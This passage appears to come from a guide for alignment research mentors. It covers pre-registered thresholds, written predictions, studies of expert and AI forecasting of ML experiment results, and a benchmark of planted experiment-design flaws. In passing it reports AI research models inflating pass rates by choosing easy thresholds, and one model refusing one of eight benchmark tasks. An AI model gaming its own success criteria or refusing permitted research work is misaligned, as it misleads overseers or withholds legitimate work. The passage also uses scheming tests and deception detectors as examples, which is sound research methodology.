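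Three AI reviewers read all four results as evidence that they do. In three of the sets, the threshold was a difference of 5 percentage points, and the experiments passed. In the fourth, it was 8 points, and the experiment failed. Recording only passes and failures would have made the four results appear to disagree.

Of the 369 experiments that the auditors considered sound, 135 passed and 234 missed. The reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the misses, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and inconclusive in 20% of the passes.

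Plain thresholds compared the measured value with a number, while stricter ones required the whole confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, to lie beyond that number. Sound experiments passed 45% of the time with plain thresholds and 22% with stricter ones. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol mostly chose stricter thresholds, but they also proposed more of the unusual experiments, so strictness may not explain the whole difference. A high pass rate is a poor sign of good research taste because a model can raise it by choosing easy thresholds.

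### Setting a threshold in a plan review

The mentor can set the threshold by starting from the decision. In the sycophancy plan, the decision is whether to spend another week on the work. If that week would be justified by flattery falling 5 points further in the trained model than in the control copy, then the threshold is 5, even though 8 would look more impressive.

Next, a mentor can check whether the plan collects enough data. Suppose each copy of the model answers 200 separate test conversations and flatters in about half of them. The 95% confidence interval on the difference between copies is then roughly ±10 points, so the experiment can't reliably distinguish a 5-point difference from an 8-point one, or from zero. With 800 conversations per copy, the interval narrows to about ±5. This calculation takes a minute and may show that the planned test is too small to give a clear answer.

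The plan should also give the next step for each result. Kanke's form had a field for the larger study that a pass would justify, but none for what to do after a miss. The reviewers' form had more useful options: run a larger study, run one more small experiment, make a repair, or stop. With 800 conversations and a threshold of 5 points, a measured drop of 12 points would justify continuing, and a rise of 1 point would justify stopping. A drop of 6 points would call for more data, if it is easy to collect.

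A repair is the right response when something the test relies on has failed. For example, if the original model hardly flatters anyone on these questions, there is almost no flattery for training to reduce, so a miss is weak evidence about the method. The mentee can check this before training begins.

The mentee should report the measured difference and its interval as well as the verdict. If the original threshold turns out to be badly chosen, the mentee should still keep it for this experiment and can set a better one in the next plan.

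How strict a mentor should be depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the worked example, it was right to continue at any probability above 29%, far below the confidence a published claim would need. A mentor who requires the whole interval to clear the threshold in a first test may end projects that were worth another week. The stricter standard makes more sense later, when the mentee wants to tell other people that the training makes models honest.

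## Asking the junior researcher to predict the result: a puzzle exercise and a physics course

A registered threshold sets which result counts as a success, but a mentee can choose one without considering how likely that result is. A mentor who also asks for a probability may catch overconfidence before it wastes a week, and the mentee may learn more from the result after committing to a guess. An informal exercise with alignment researchers shows how wrong such guesses can be. The evidence that guessing helps people learn comes from classrooms and memory laboratories.

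### Nine failed predictions in a puzzle game

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, blocks of words on the board spell out the rules of each level. If the player pushes a block out of "WALL IS STOP", walls no longer stop anything. Players normally learn how a level works by moving around and trying things. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (Raemon, 2024) describes a workshop exercise that forbids this. Participants study the level, write down a complete plan with a probability for each step, and only then move, aiming to solve the level on the first attempt.

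Raemon published the account on 18 July 2024, some months after trying the exercise on three young alignment researchers, one at a time. Two were new to the game and had got through the opening levels fairly easily before reaching a harder one. The third had played before. Each studied the hard level and decided that it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. Each gave that assumption about a 70% chance, carried out the plan, and failed because the assumption was false. All three then failed the same way twice more with new assumptions, again giving each about a 70% chance, except that one researcher lowered a single forecast to 60%.

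If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the outcomes independent, the chance of nine failures would have been

0.3⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 0.000026

or about 1 in 38,000. But the outcomes were probably not independent. Each researcher made three predictions about one level, and a single misunderstanding of that level could sink all three plans. If each person's predictions stood or fell together, there were in effect only three predictions, and three failures at 70% would happen about once in 37 tries. The exercise also produces more failures than successes to count, because a player who solves the level stops and a player who fails tries again. And the nine leave out the easier levels that the newcomers had already solved.

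The multiplication is valid even when the outcomes are linked, as long as each forecast takes the earlier failures fully into account. The researchers had watched their earlier forecasts fail before they made the later ones, and someone who fully accounted for those failures would have given a lower number the second time. So the sessions are decent evidence that these three people didn't learn enough from being wrong, but three people and one game are poor evidence of how overconfident alignment researchers are in general.

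Raemon was most interested in how the researchers arrived at 70%. They said aloud that the level was impossible unless the assumption held, and often added that they wouldn't normally have thought the assumption likely, but they still rated it as probable. They treated the plan's need for the assumption as evidence for it, which he describes as slipping into a more convenient world.

This reasoning makes some sense in a puzzle. The level does have a solution, so if every other route is ruled out, the doubtful assumption must be true. The players wrongly thought they had checked every other route. A research problem may have no solution, so a mentee who believes that training on polite corrections must teach honesty, because otherwise the project has no point, has even less reason for confidence than the players had.

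A later group, which mixed younger and more experienced people from AI safety, did better. One solved a level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success. A third gave each of three attempts roughly even odds, failed all three, and was shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were. Several people in this group were already pessimists, so experience may not explain the improvement.

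Puzzle designers guarantee a solution, limit what can happen and give clear feedback, but they also make levels more counterintuitive than the world usually is, so Raemon doesn't claim that a puzzle is much like a research project. He expects working researchers to become at least decent at predicting results in their own field, through trial and error and mentors' help. He is less hopeful about fields that are new to them. He became good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but found the skill transferred poorly to questions he cared about.

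The exercise can also support the case for running experiments right away. If the rules had let the researchers push one block and watch what happened, they would have had less need to guess. Discussing a forecast is more worthwhile when each attempt takes days.

### Seven demonstrations in a physics course

Physics teachers like to show a demonstration and then explain it. Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004), in *Classroom demonstrations*, tested how much students learn from this, and whether they learn more if they first predict the result. Their study used seven demonstrations over a semester in an introductory Harvard course for 133 premedical students, who met weekly in sections of 15 to 20. In one, two balls rolled along tracks with the same start and finish, but one track dipped in the middle, and the students compared the travel times.

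Each week, a section either skipped the demonstration or saw it in one of three ways. The researchers rotated the sections so that every student experienced each arrangement about equally often. At the end of the semester, the students took a test in which they had to predict and explain the outcomes of the same seven situations, with no reminder that they had seen them in class. The researchers analysed 122 complete tests, or 854 answers.

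| What the students had done | Answers | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not seen the demonstration | 297 | 61% | 22% | 0 min |
| Watched, then heard the explanation | 220 | 70% | 24% | 11 min |
| Predicted, watched, heard the explanation | 179 | 77% | 30% | 13 min |
| Predicted, watched, discussed, heard the explanation | 158 | 82% | 32% | 21 min |

Students who only watched the demonstration did 9 points better on outcomes than students who saw no demonstration, but only 2 points better on explanations. Writing down a prediction first took two extra minutes and raised those gains to 16 and 8 points. Discussion took another eight minutes and added little. Even in the best group, about two-thirds of the explanations were still wrong or incomplete.

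The published significance tests compare each group with the students who saw no demonstration. The study is less conclusive about whether predicting and watching is better than just watching, which matters more to a mentor. The published rates and group sizes give an advantage of 7 percentage points for outcomes (95% confidence interval about −2 to 16) and 6 for explanations (about −3 to 15). Pooling the two groups that made predictions raises the advantage to 9 points for outcomes (2 to 17) and 7 for explanations (−1 to 14), but some of that gain may come from the discussion. These intervals are rough because they treat each student's seven answers as unrelated. Predicting probably helped, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

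Crouch and colleagues also recorded the predictions students made in class. Students who chose from a list of possible outcomes were right only 26% of the time. Those in the discussion groups wrote their own answer before seeing the list, and were right 41% of the time. Writing an answer may have made them think harder, or the other students may have been drawn to plausible wrong answers on the list. Most predictions were wrong in both groups, so any benefit can't have depended on guessing correctly.

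The physics instructor knew the right answer and explained it within minutes. A mentee's situation is different because when an experiment contradicts the mentee's prediction, the mistake may be in the prediction or in the code.

### Surprise, attention and confident mistakes

*Predicting as a learning strategy* (Brod, 2021) reviews why making a prediction might help people learn. Some of the benefit probably comes from searching memory for an answer, which brings related knowledge to mind. Brod argues that a wrong prediction also makes the correct answer surprising, and that people remember the answer better because the surprise draws their attention to it.

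The supporting experiments compare people who predict an answer with people who see the correct answer and then say what they would have predicted. Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge did this with geography questions in *When generating a prediction boosts learning* (2018), while measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened at unexpected answers only when people had predicted first. In a second experiment, on football results, people were better at remembering results they had predicted wrongly than results they had judged only afterwards.

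*Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information* (Brod, Greve and colleagues, 2022) tested 23 pupils aged 10 to 14 on questions such as how many out of ten animal species are insects. Predicting first did not improve memory overall, but it helped the pupils remember answers that were far from their prediction, which they otherwise tended to forget. Among 28 university students who all predicted first, memory was again best for answers either very close to the prediction or far from it, and this pattern was stronger when the students had felt confident.

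In the same experiment, the pupils missed the correct number by 2.36 on average when they predicted in advance, but by only 1.63 when they saw the answer first and then stated what they would have predicted. Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that one would have known the answer all along, made their errors look about 30% smaller. A mentee who tries to recall an expectation after seeing the result could easily underestimate their error in the same way.

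Once people see the right answer, they are more likely to correct an error they felt sure of than one they had doubts about. Psychologists call this hypercorrection, and surprise is the usual explanation. But Brod points out that the studies had no comparison group that answered without predicting first, so they can't show that the prediction caused the improvement. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* reports that the effect was still there a week later, but that people had corrected fewer errors by then and were more likely to repeat an old error if they had been confident of it.

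Newer experiments cast doubt on the role of surprise. *Accurate Predictions Facilitate Robust Memory Encoding Independently From Stimulus Probability* (Huang, Furness and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people saw positions from a board game and guessed where the next piece would go. Software tracked their eyes and could place the piece where they were looking or somewhere else. In the larger experiment, which had 95 participants and a preregistered analysis plan, people remembered moves better when they had predicted them correctly, and large errors did not improve memory. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the errors taught the players nothing new about the game. A surprising research result can teach a good deal, so the finding may not carry over to research.

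In *Does signed prediction error drive declarative memory*, Gurunandan, Greve and colleagues (2026) first repeated a well-known type of experiment. English speakers saw an English word with four Swahili words and guessed the translation from one, two or four options. As in earlier studies, they remembered the correct pair better when the feedback was more surprising. But the researchers then noticed that each step of the task, such as looking at the options and choosing one, could leave its own memory of a word pair. A simulation showed that these memories could produce the whole pattern without any effect of surprise. When the researchers redesigned the task so that people could always choose from all four words and rated their confidence, the effect of surprise disappeared. Greve had also worked on the trivia experiments, so some of this doubt comes from researchers who had earlier supported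 the idea.

Everyone in the Swahili experiments guessed, so the result weakens the surprise explanation but doesn't show whether guessing is better than not guessing. For adults, other kinds of active thinking may work as well as guessing. In *Cognitive Prerequisites for Generative Learning*, Breitwieser and Brod (2021) asked 25 children and 25 university students to predict a fact or think of an example before seeing it. The children remembered more after predicting, but the students did about equally well with both.

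### Getting the prediction on paper

In a plan review, the mentor can ask the mentee to write down a numerical prediction and the reason for it before the mentor gives any opinion of the plan. In the sycophancy experiment, the mentee might predict that the copy trained on corrections will flatter users 12 points less often than the control copy, with a 75% chance that the difference exceeds the 5-point threshold. The reason might be that the training conversations cover the same kinds of mistake as the test.

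The best reason to write the prediction down is to guard against hindsight bias. If the difference turns out to be 2 points, the mentee may sincerely remember having expected a small effect and see nothing to explain. With a written prediction of 12 points, the mentee can see the discrepancy and look for its cause. This helps even if surprise doesn't improve memory.

A number is harder to reinterpret than a word such as "probably", which fits almost any result. A number also lets the mentor check whether the forecast is consistent. Suppose the experiment can pass only if the untrained model flatters people often enough to leave room for improvement, the training carries over to new topics, and the test detects the change. If the mentee puts these at 90%, 80% and 80%, and they are roughly independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%. The overall forecast of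 75% is then too high, and the mentee has to lower it or defend higher numbers for the parts.

The mentee's reason for a prediction gives the mentor something to question, and giving it may help the mentee learn too. Brod and Breitwieser (2019), in *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning*, found that predicting made people more curious than thinking of examples did, but didn't help them remember the facts any better. Participants said that giving examples did more than predicting to connect the facts with what they already knew. Asking a mentee to explain a prediction might supply that connection, though the study didn't test this.

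If the reason depends on a doubtful assumption, the mentor can apply the lesson from Baba Is You and ask whether the mentee would find the assumption equally likely if the project didn't depend on it. If the mentee's estimate drops from 70% to 30%, the assumption is probably worth checking first, as long as that takes little effort.

The mentor should stay quiet until the mentee has committed to a number, because a junior person can easily shift towards a senior person's view. It is also better not to offer a list of possible results, given how the Harvard students did with one. The mentor can write down a forecast at the same time, and they can then discuss why their forecasts differ. They should not treat the mentor's number as the correct answer, and how well experts forecast such experiments is a separate question.

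After the run, the mentor and mentee compare the result with both forecasts. If the mentee was confident and wrong, it makes sense to bring up the mistake again a week or two later, since confident errors tend to return.

Judging a mentee's calibration takes longer. Even a calibrated person who gives 70% to each of ten independent predictions will get five or fewer right about 15% of the time, so a poor score on ten predictions is weak evidence of poor calibration. A mentee who writes one small prediction every working day will have 50 by the end of a ten-week fellowship, which is enough to reveal serious overconfidence. But a mentor who praises accuracy too much may push the mentee towards experiments with obvious results, a tendency that Kanke's AI models already had.

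None of these studies tested whether researchers learn more from their own experiments when they predict the results. The alignment researchers in Raemon's exercise were solving puzzles, and no group planned without giving probabilities. Brod limits his review to simple facts and leaves out changes in how people understand a subject, though those changes are what a mentor usually hopes for. The studies also don't show that people who predict results later design better experiments.

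Still, a prediction takes only a few minutes and doesn't delay a run, so even a mentor who prefers quick experiments to long discussions can ask for one. A mentee who runs several small experiments a week could test how predicting affects their memory of the results. They would toss a coin before each run to decide whether to write a prediction, then try to recall all the results a month later.

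## How well experts and AI models predict machine learning experiments

When a mentor and mentee both write down a forecast, the mentor's is often more pessimistic. A mentee who hears "this will not work" from an experienced researcher will usually drop the idea, so it matters how often those predictions are right. There is little direct evidence about how accurate alignment mentors are, but several groups have asked experts or AI models to predict the results of experiments in machine learning and other fields, then compared the predictions with the actual results.

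### Forty-five pairs of research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They removed the results and asked which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They recruited 25 language model researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of these pairs. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, and most had published on their topic.

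The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. The best expert on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, would have brought this to 27 pairs, or 60.0%. The team's own system, which combined GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs with a tool for finding relevant papers, was right on 29, or 64.4%. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77% of the time, while models without this training were close to 50%.

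With only 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of the experts' vote runs from about 35% to 63%, so they may have had some skill. The experts didn't agree much, though. Each matched their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

Wen and colleagues asked each model about every pair of ideas twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the pair as wrong if the answer changed. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, so an untrained model that scored near 50% could still have some ability.

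Published pairs leave out most of the ideas that failed, so the team also tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with its baseline. The system was right on 63.6% of them. This test is closer to a mentee's situation, and the result is well below 77%, though with only 33 pairs, luck could have affected it considerably. Implementing each idea had taken researchers 103 hours on average, so even a modestly accurate forecast could save a lot of work.

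In 2025, both experts and models that hadn't been trained on past results looked close to useless as forecasters. Such training still helps. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built 11,488 pairs of ideas and trained small models that beat much larger untrained ones at this task (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, 2026). But the best untrained models are now clearly better than chance, at least on smaller experiments.

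### Predicting the size of an effect

The evidence for that comes from *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), which used working solutions to eight past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The tasks included identifying dog breeds from photographs and spotting toxic comments. Three AI models proposed 288 changes to these solutions, such as averaging in the predictions of a second model, then made the changes and ran the code. Half the proposals were meant to improve the score and half to make it worse, but all had to look like something a competent researcher might suggest.

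Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact changes to the code. After removing failed runs and unusable predictions, Bansal and colleagues had 269 ideas to analyse. They divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task, so that they could compare tasks. For each model they then fitted a straight line:

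predicted change = a + b × actual change

R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that this line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line, and 0 if the predictions have no linear relation to the results. The slope, b, is how much the prediction rises for each unit of actual change.

| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
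| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2σ. Enlarging its forecasts to correct for this would be a mistake, because a reviewer has to estimate the result from the prediction. Regressing predictions on results gives a slope of 0.61 and an R² of 0.49, so the slope for estimating results from predictions is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1σ, the best guess is therefore a gain of 0.8σ. The model misses large effects because it often can't tell which ideas will have them.

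An R² of 0.49 is more useful than it sounds for choosing among many ideas. If predictions and results follow bell curves, the idea a model ranks first has on average √R² times the best idea's advantage over the average idea. For Opus 5.5, √R² is 0.7. The best of ten ideas is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the average idea, so Opus 5.5's first choice would be about 1.08 standard deviations better, while a random choice would on average be no better.

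The same number looks less useful for rejecting an idea. Under the same assumptions, an idea whose forecast is one standard deviation below average still has about a 16% chance of turning out better than average. One of GPT-6 Astra's deliberately bad proposals was to penalise large weights ten times more heavily at the start of training a dog breed classifier. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1.00σ.

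Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. Some individual results were easy to predict. In a task about predicting which online requests for a free pizza succeed, one proposal added a column with the giver's username. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ and the actual gain was 2.75σ, presumably because a request has a named giver only if somebody sent a pizza. A good reviewer would predict the same jump but still object to the experiment, because the column reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

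The three strongest models made worse predictions when they saw only the idea and not the code changes, although most of these differences were within the margin of error. A mentor who hears an idea described without seeing the code changes may be at a similar disadvantage.

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the models' error may be noise that nobody could have predicted. But the mix of good and deliberately bad ideas probably made the forecasts look better than they would on a mentee's own list, where every idea is meant to work. The experiments were also tiny, limited to 15 minutes each.

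### Judgement with feedback

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the broader skill of choosing an experiment, interpreting its result and choosing the next one. The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, builds and runs it on a single processor, with 40 hours of computing in total. Twenty-four experts from organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted eight tasks, with at least two people on each. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

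The result is a "compute multiplier". If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because results differed greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. Fable 5.1 came next among models in the standard set-up, at 1.72, but its interval of 0.75 to 3.70 includes 1, which would mean no advantage over the best expert.

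Opus 5.5 is therefore probably better than strong experts at this kind of work, but that doesn't mean it can predict from a plan alone whether it will succeed. It proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, compared with the experts' 49 or so, and could correct its course after each result. The multiplier combines foresight with learning from feedback, and a mentor reviewing a plan can rely only on foresight.

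Jaffe and Sherburn tested foresight separately by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The models also saw the earlier experiments from the same attempt, with their scores. To make errors comparable, the researchers divided each one by the typical change between successive scores in that attempt. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.608. Rerunning some experiments nine times suggested that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211 because of noise. The best models had errors about halfway between these two figures. No human experts took this test, so it can't show whether a mentor would have done better.

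An AI monitor read every proposed experiment before it ran and sent some back. Three-quarters of the experts' rejections were for giving too little detail. Their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. The experts seem to have learned from the monitor to write fuller plans, though perhaps only in the form it accepted, and there was no comparison group without a monitor.

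### Knowing which results are predictable

A forecaster who is usually wrong can still be useful if they know which of their forecasts to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts correctly answered about 20% of the questions they were given in their own specialities, and fifteen AI models scored between 14% and 26%. Many questions required a number or a written answer, so these scores aren't comparable with the 50% that guessing gives on a choice between two ideas.

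The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. Since they got only 20% right overall, at most about a quarter of the questions can have been in that top group. The models' own ratings had almost no relation to their accuracy. But the models did better on questions the experts considered predictable, so a mentor might get more from an AI forecast by first judging whether the question has a foreseeable answer. The models in this study were older than the ones Bansal and colleagues tested, and newer ones may judge their own forecasts better. In Kanke's study of 415 small experiments, for instance, the models' probabilities beat a forecast based on pass rates alone.

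Experts don't always know when their predictions are likely to be right. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a study of 15 people with at least two years' experience of A/B testing, in which a company compares two versions of a web page by showing them to different visitors. They judged 50 past tests and were right 48.5% of the time overall and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident.

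They also agreed with each other far more than Wen and colleagues' experts did. If n people's judgements have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fifteen people with a correlation of 0.54 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent people. Their majority vote got 24 of the 50 right, which was no better than asking one person. A mentee who gets the same "no" from three mentors in one research group should not count it as three separate pieces of evidence.

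One possible reason for the difference is that scientists can sometimes derive a result from well-established principles, while web page layout may have no such principles. A mentee can therefore ask what the mentor's forecast is based on. The forecast deserves much more weight if the mentor has watched two similar runs fail for a known reason than if the idea just seems unpromising to them.

### What a mentor's "no" is worth

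A mentor's forecast works like the tests in the earlier example, where the mentee gave the claim a 40% chance of being true and would continue at anything above 29%. The best experts in Wen and colleagues' study were right 60% of the time. A forecast from a mentor that accurate wouldn't help the mentee decide, just as the 60% test didn't, because the mentee should continue even after a "no".

If the mentor is right 82% of the time, as Opus 5.5 was about the direction of a change, a "no" lowers the chance that the claim is true to 13%, and the full project is no longer worth doing. But continuing with a true claim was worth 10, so a conclusive first test would still be worth about 1.3 (0.13 × 10), before subtracting the time it takes. That is about a third of the 4 lost on a failed project, so if a failed project wastes a week, the mentee can reasonably spend a day and a half checking whether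 the mentor is wrong.

A forecast therefore seldom justifies a veto, but it can justify ranking an idea lower or requiring a small test before a large run. A veto makes more sense when the run is very expensive, no smaller test would be informative, and the mentor has seen very similar experiments fail.

When there are several candidate experiments, the mentor can rank them by forecast and the mentee can start at the top. The ranking should also account for how much the mentee would learn from each result. An AI model can provide a second ranking at little cost, preferably based on the written plan and any existing code.

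It is uncertain how far these results apply to alignment, because the machine learning studies all used tasks with clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the baseline came from experts who could see their scores. Many alignment questions are harder still, since researchers don't agree on what the right score would be. In the sycophancy plan, a mentor might correctly predict that flattery will fall by 6 points and still be unable to judge reliably whether the model has become more honest. Forecasters also have less to learn from when past experiments have no agreed outcome. Some of the most important results are also surprises. Researchers surveyed about emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model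 behave badly in unrelated situations, largely failed to predict it.

These error rates apply to predictions about how an experiment will turn out. A mentor who says "this will not work" may instead mean that the comparison is unfair or that the data contains the answers. The mentee can check such an objection against the plan, and it may be decisive even if the mentor cannot predict the result.

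## Design flaws visible in a written plan: the Tampered ML benchmark

A careful reader can find some flaws in a written plan, such as an unfair comparison or test data that has leaked into training. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models find such flaws, using 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. One proposal in each pair is faithful to a published machine learning paper, and the other is the same proposal with one planted flaw, which changes about 2% of the text. A model reads both and chooses the one with the sounder method.

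Ebadian and colleagues want to know whether AI could take over parts of alignment research. A system that can't recognise a flawed experiment would quickly produce misleading results there. Their work is also useful to mentors, who have to find the same flaws without a second version of the plan for comparison.

### Building and filtering the pairs

The proposals come from 981 papers that three leading machine learning conferences chose for talks or "spotlights" between 2024 and 2026. An AI model scored candidate papers on criteria such as having a testable hypothesis and at least two concrete experiments. Another model rewrote an experiment from each suitable paper as a proposal, leaving out the results, then planned a flaw and edited it into a copy of the proposal.

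A flaw is easy to plant badly. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes a first attempt in which the software added a sentence naming the flaw and the detector searched for the same phrases. The detector found 100% of the flaws, but this result did not measure its judgement.

Ebadian and colleagues used several AI checks to avoid such problems. The original proposal had to match the paper and make sense on its own. The edit had to contradict the paper, since it might otherwise describe a variant that the paper's researchers had also run. It also had to change what somebody would do, so that no single experiment could satisfy both versions. A reader had to be able to find the flaw without the paper, and the wording could not reveal the tampering.

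Claude models wrote the flaws and carried out these checks, so their mistakes could have shaped the benchmark. Ebadian and colleagues therefore asked 92 people with graduate-level training in machine learning to review 210 pairs of designs, with one person reviewing each pair. Reviewers first chose the design they thought was sounder, without knowing which was the original. They then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and serious enough to make the design clearly worse.

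The validators accepted 166 of the 210 flaws, or 79%. The sample contained extra pairs that strong models had failed. After adjusting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). The validators considered most of the rejected flaws to be reasonable alternatives or trade-offs. About one pair in seven may therefore have no clear right answer, so even a perfect reviewer would probably score below 100%.

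### Eight kinds of flaw

The benchmark's flaws fall into eight categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Flaw | Example in an alignment plan | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | One copy of a model trains on polite corrections and the other on ordinary chats, but the corrections are four times as long. | What else differs between the two conditions? |
| Blocked mechanism | The plan tests whether a model schemes when it can reason privately, but limits its reasoning to 20 words. | Could the effect happen at all under these settings? |
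| Measurement mismatch | The claim is about honesty, but the score counts how often the model says "I'm not sure". | What could raise this score if the claim were false? |
| Unfair comparison | The mentee tries 50 settings for a new lie detector and runs the linear probe once, with default settings. | Did the baseline get the same data, tuning and computing? |
| Degenerate comparison | The plan compares a strict and a lenient safety filter on prompts so harmless that neither would block any of them. | Could these two conditions give different results? |
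| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | A method for combining several judges assumes that they make independent errors, but the plan uses five copies of one model. | What does the method assume, and is that true here? |
| Circular evaluation | An AI judge's ratings train a model to be honest, and the same judge then decides whether the training worked. | Did whatever shaped the model also grade it? |
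| Data leakage | The mentee sets a deception detector's alarm threshold using the transcripts on which its accuracy will be reported. | Has anything in the test set influenced training or tuning? |

Confounded comparisons account for 20.5% of the pairs, unmet theoretical prerequisites for 7.8% and data leakage for 2.8%. The other five categories make up the remaining 69%. These figures cover flaws that an AI model planted and that passed the checks. They don't measure how common each kind is in real plans, so the low share for leakage is no reason for a mentor to skip the question about it.

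Leakage can also get past reviewers of finished work. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) tested several AI models on a published gesture-recognition paper, and all of them detected that its training and test data were not independent. The test covered only one paper, and leakage is a well-known problem that probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

Blocked mechanisms and degenerate comparisons deserve particular attention in safety research because they tend to produce a null result. The code runs, the two conditions score the same, and the mentee concludes that the model doesn't scheme or that the lenient filter is good enough. A confounded comparison usually gives a false success, which others may try to reproduce, while a false null result is more likely to end the project and, in safety work, can also be falsely reassuring.

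The measurement question is a short way to check the reasoning that links an experiment to a safety claim. Sparse autoencoder research failed this check in 2024. The mentee's original sycophancy plan failed it too, and also had a confounded comparison.

A plan could pass all eight questions and still have other flaws. An earlier benchmark, *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), used eleven types of weakness in published papers, including testing on too few datasets, misdescribing earlier work, and leaving out ablations, which are reruns with one component removed to see how much it contributes.

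### Scores and the order of presentation

Ebadian and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, showed the model each pair in both orders and counted the pair as correct only if the model chose the original both times, so guessing would score 25%. A model that always chose the first proposal would score zero, but it would have been right about half the time if each pair had been shown only once, in random order.

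Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Three somewhat older models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged about 69%. All three were right on 963 pairs and wrong on 290. The validators accepted only 66% of the flaws they reviewed from those 290, so some of these failures are due to errors in the benchmark. Ebadian and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which did well in the forecasting studies and may do better here too.

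Many errors came from the order of the two designs alone. When the order was swapped, Opus 4.6 changed its answer on 871 pairs, nearly half of the total, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 changed theirs on about 14%. These reversals made up 56% of all failures among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In the other 44%, the model chose the flawed design both times.

When a model answered correctly in one order but preferred the flawed design in the other, its correct answer usually came from finding the flaw rather than from a lucky guess. Ebadian and colleagues had Opus 4.7 read the explanations behind 8,781 such correct answers from 19 models. Of these explanations, 85.5% named the planted flaw and gave the correct reason why it mattered.

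A mentee choosing between two designs can therefore ask the AI model twice, with the order of the designs reversed, and read both explanations if the answers differ. One of the explanations probably contains a real objection.

### Detail mistaken for rigour

When models chose the flawed proposal, they often mentioned the flaw in their explanations and then excused it. Some treated common practice as proof that a method was valid. Others repeated the flawed proposal's own justification as if it were evidence, or took extra detail as a sign of care. Models also criticised both designs without working out which problem invalidated the conclusion, and applied sound principles where they didn't fit. Sometimes a model relied on what it remembered of the original paper instead of the text provided.

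In a practice example for the human validators, the flawed design tuned its settings directly on the test set. It also included a phrase about following established best practices, which made it sound more rigorous without changing the method.

The same thing could happen with the sycophancy plan. In one version, the mentee will test the final model on 400 new conversations. In another, the mentee will save twelve checkpoints during training, test each on the same 400 conversations with three random seeds, and report the best average. The second version uses the test set to choose the model, so the reported score will probably be too high, even though the plan is more precise and describes a common habit.

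On 896 harder pairs, telling Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one design contained a flaw improved both models' scores. Naming the category of flaw brought the largest further gain. Reviewing each design separately and sorting the objections by severity also helped, and didn't require telling the models that either design had been tampered with. More reasoning time helped every model with adjustable reasoning effort, though with diminishing returns.

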